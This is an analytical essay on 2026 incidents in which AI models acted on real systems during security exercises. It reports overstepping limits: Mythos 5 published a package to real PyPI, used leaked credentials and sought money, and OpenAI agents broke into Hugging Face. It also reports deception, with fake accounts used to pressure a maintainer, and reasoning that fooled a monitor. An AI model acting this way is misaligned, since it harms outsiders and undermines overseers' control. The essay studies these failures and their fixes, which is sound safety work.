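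The task didn't require money, but Mythos 5 sought it because its plan had reached a step that money could solve. Omohundro predicted this kind of reasoning for a chess robot that steals resources. Mythos 5 treated the money as part of the exercise, speculating that the simulation's payment service might have a button for pretend payments. But the services it tried were real, so the money it sought for a supposed exercise would also have been useful in the real world.

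Mythos 5 searched briefly for money and turned to another plan after the search failed. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. This fits the view, from the earlier dispute about chess bots, that agents with real-world training will pursue only local instrumental goals. But a local goal can still lead an agent to try to spend other people's money.

Some of the harm was a side effect. Mythos 5 meant the package for the fictional company's computers, and the 15 systems that installed it probably all belonged to security firms that scan new software. But when one of those systems leaked its credentials, Mythos 5 deliberately used them. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

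### Did the models believe it?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said its models had been led to believe, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were simulated. But it criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone, and it was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped after recognizing a real company.

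By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now identified two alignment failures. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI's bot protection looked real, and wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

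Anthropic's researchers took each result that Mythos 5 had received during the run and showed it, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled only three of them, about 1%, as signs of the real internet.

Part of this gap is reasonable, because Anthropic had told the model in the run that it had no internet access, while the copies judged each result without that background. But evidence should add up. If a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation and then sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet, it should end up about 91% sure that the internet is real.

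That calculation fails if a simulation could copy the internet perfectly, because then no observation would count against being in one. The research model reasoned this way and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. But building such a replica would be an enormous project for a hacking exercise, so the model should have given this theory a very low probability from the start.

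### Changing the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5's stated belief guided its actions, the researchers returned to points in its run, edited what it had just seen, and let it continue many times. When the edits gave stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to publishing the package, it said the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as without the edits.

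Mythos 5 stopped publishing the package by its original route only when the researchers added an unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy. With that line added, it never used the original route, but in 22% of the continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

Suppose an agent values the flag at 1, expects an attack to obtain it half the time, and counts harm to real people as a loss of 20. If r is its probability that the target is real, it should attack only when

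0.5 > 20r,

or when r is below 2.5%. In one follow-up, a researcher asked Mythos 5 for this probability and it answered 5%. Asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. With these illustrative values, the first estimate rules out the attack and the second allows it.

Mythos 5 seems to have decided what to do before estimating the risk, whereas an agent that weighed the risk honestly would estimate it first. When it had admitted some possibility of real harm and was asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it retreated to complete certainty that the target was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back. The effect of the unambiguous message shows that it was not completely indifferent to whether the target was real, but weaker evidence changed what it said much more than what it did.

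I would put less weight on Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal activity. Anthropic sometimes found signals suggesting that the environment was real while Mythos 5 was calling it simulated, but considers this evidence weak because its tools can produce false explanations. The edited runs are also limited because they started partway through, so the model may have been continuing behavior already in the transcript.

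The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real.

Opus 4.7 acted against a company's system even when it believed the company was real. When researchers asked it at various points whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorized to be there, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise and the name matched. Adding a record that showed the business was years old barely changed how often it acted against the company's system (69% without the record and 67% with it). A notice on that system prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%,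 mostly for actions that only read information, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, although the September report is more critical of them than the July one. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, broad access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents.

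### Repeating the test in a real simulation

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the eight models, at 12%.

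Anthropic warns against taking these figures as rates for ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. It is therefore hard to tell from the results whether a model is good at recognizing simulations or calls anything a simulation when it wants to continue.

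A related incident occurred in July 2026 during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain its actions.

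Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of AISI's test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating the people it targeted as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is being tested. This seems right if the model's reasons for saying so are often bad.

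A model's claim that its environment is simulated can also mislead whoever is supervising it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only its instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Training may have encouraged this habit, though Anthropic found no single cause. Many training tasks take place in simulated websites and applications, where a model is correct to call its surroundings simulated. In one of these tasks, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts justified this way in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, and they became less common as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded them consistently.

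Anthropic had also left some tasks designed to teach appropriate limits out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

### OpenAI's models leave a closed environment

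Unlike the models in Anthropic's exercises, which already had an open connection, OpenAI's models had to break out of an isolated environment. In July 2026, while taking a difficult security test, they escaped and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. OpenAI (2026) first described them as fixated on "a rather narrow testing goal", but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a wider range of behavior. Some agents recognized that Hugging Face was probably outside the intended scope and attacked it anyway because it might help them solve the task. Others stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. The group shared its discoveries on what *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*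 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) calls an unsanctioned message board. Collecting resources for the group is closer to the broad claim of instrumental convergence than Mythos 5's brief search for money, although the agents had started with a narrow goal. Most already had the correct flag, but they thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so their efforts gained them nothing, just as disabling a dummy off switch would gain a model nothing. Some agents refused to take part, which shows that knowing the scope was enough to stop some agents but not others.

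### A new label on the same map

Telling a language model that it is in a simulation does not restrict its world model. The warehouse robot could not plan to reach a particular truck because its map merged all the trucks into one loading dock. Labeling that map "practice building" would not change the layout it showed. Likewise, Mythos 5 could still predict that publishing software requires an account and that money can buy a phone number. Its world model contained a path from its actions through the outside world to the flag, even if it called that world simulated.

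An agent that calls a real system simulated may care less about harm, because harming a simulated company hurts nobody, but its actions still affect the real system. Mythos 5's package went to the real PyPI, and real computers installed it.

A domain-restricted agent in the same exercise would model only the exercise's machines and a fixed set of moves against them. It could not plan to buy a phone number, because its model would contain neither phones nor money. If somebody accidentally connected it to the internet, it might still attack a real machine at the wrong address and do serious damage. None of the Anthropic or OpenAI incidents involved such an agent, so they cannot show whether one would acquire an incentive to act outside its domain.

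These cases are more informative about attempts to confine a broadly trained model by describing its situation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If a model is wrongly told that it has no access and then reaches the internet, it may infer that the internet is fake. An instruction not to access the internet applies whether the internet is real or simulated.

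Instructions don't reliably stop a model from acting on real systems. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic therefore also recommends sealing the test environment, monitoring the model while it works, and checking beforehand that the task can be solved.

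Giving the model an acceptable way to quit can also help. Researchers changed the research model's instructions to let it end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When they replayed the run from the point where it discovered that its target was down, it quit within four turns every time.
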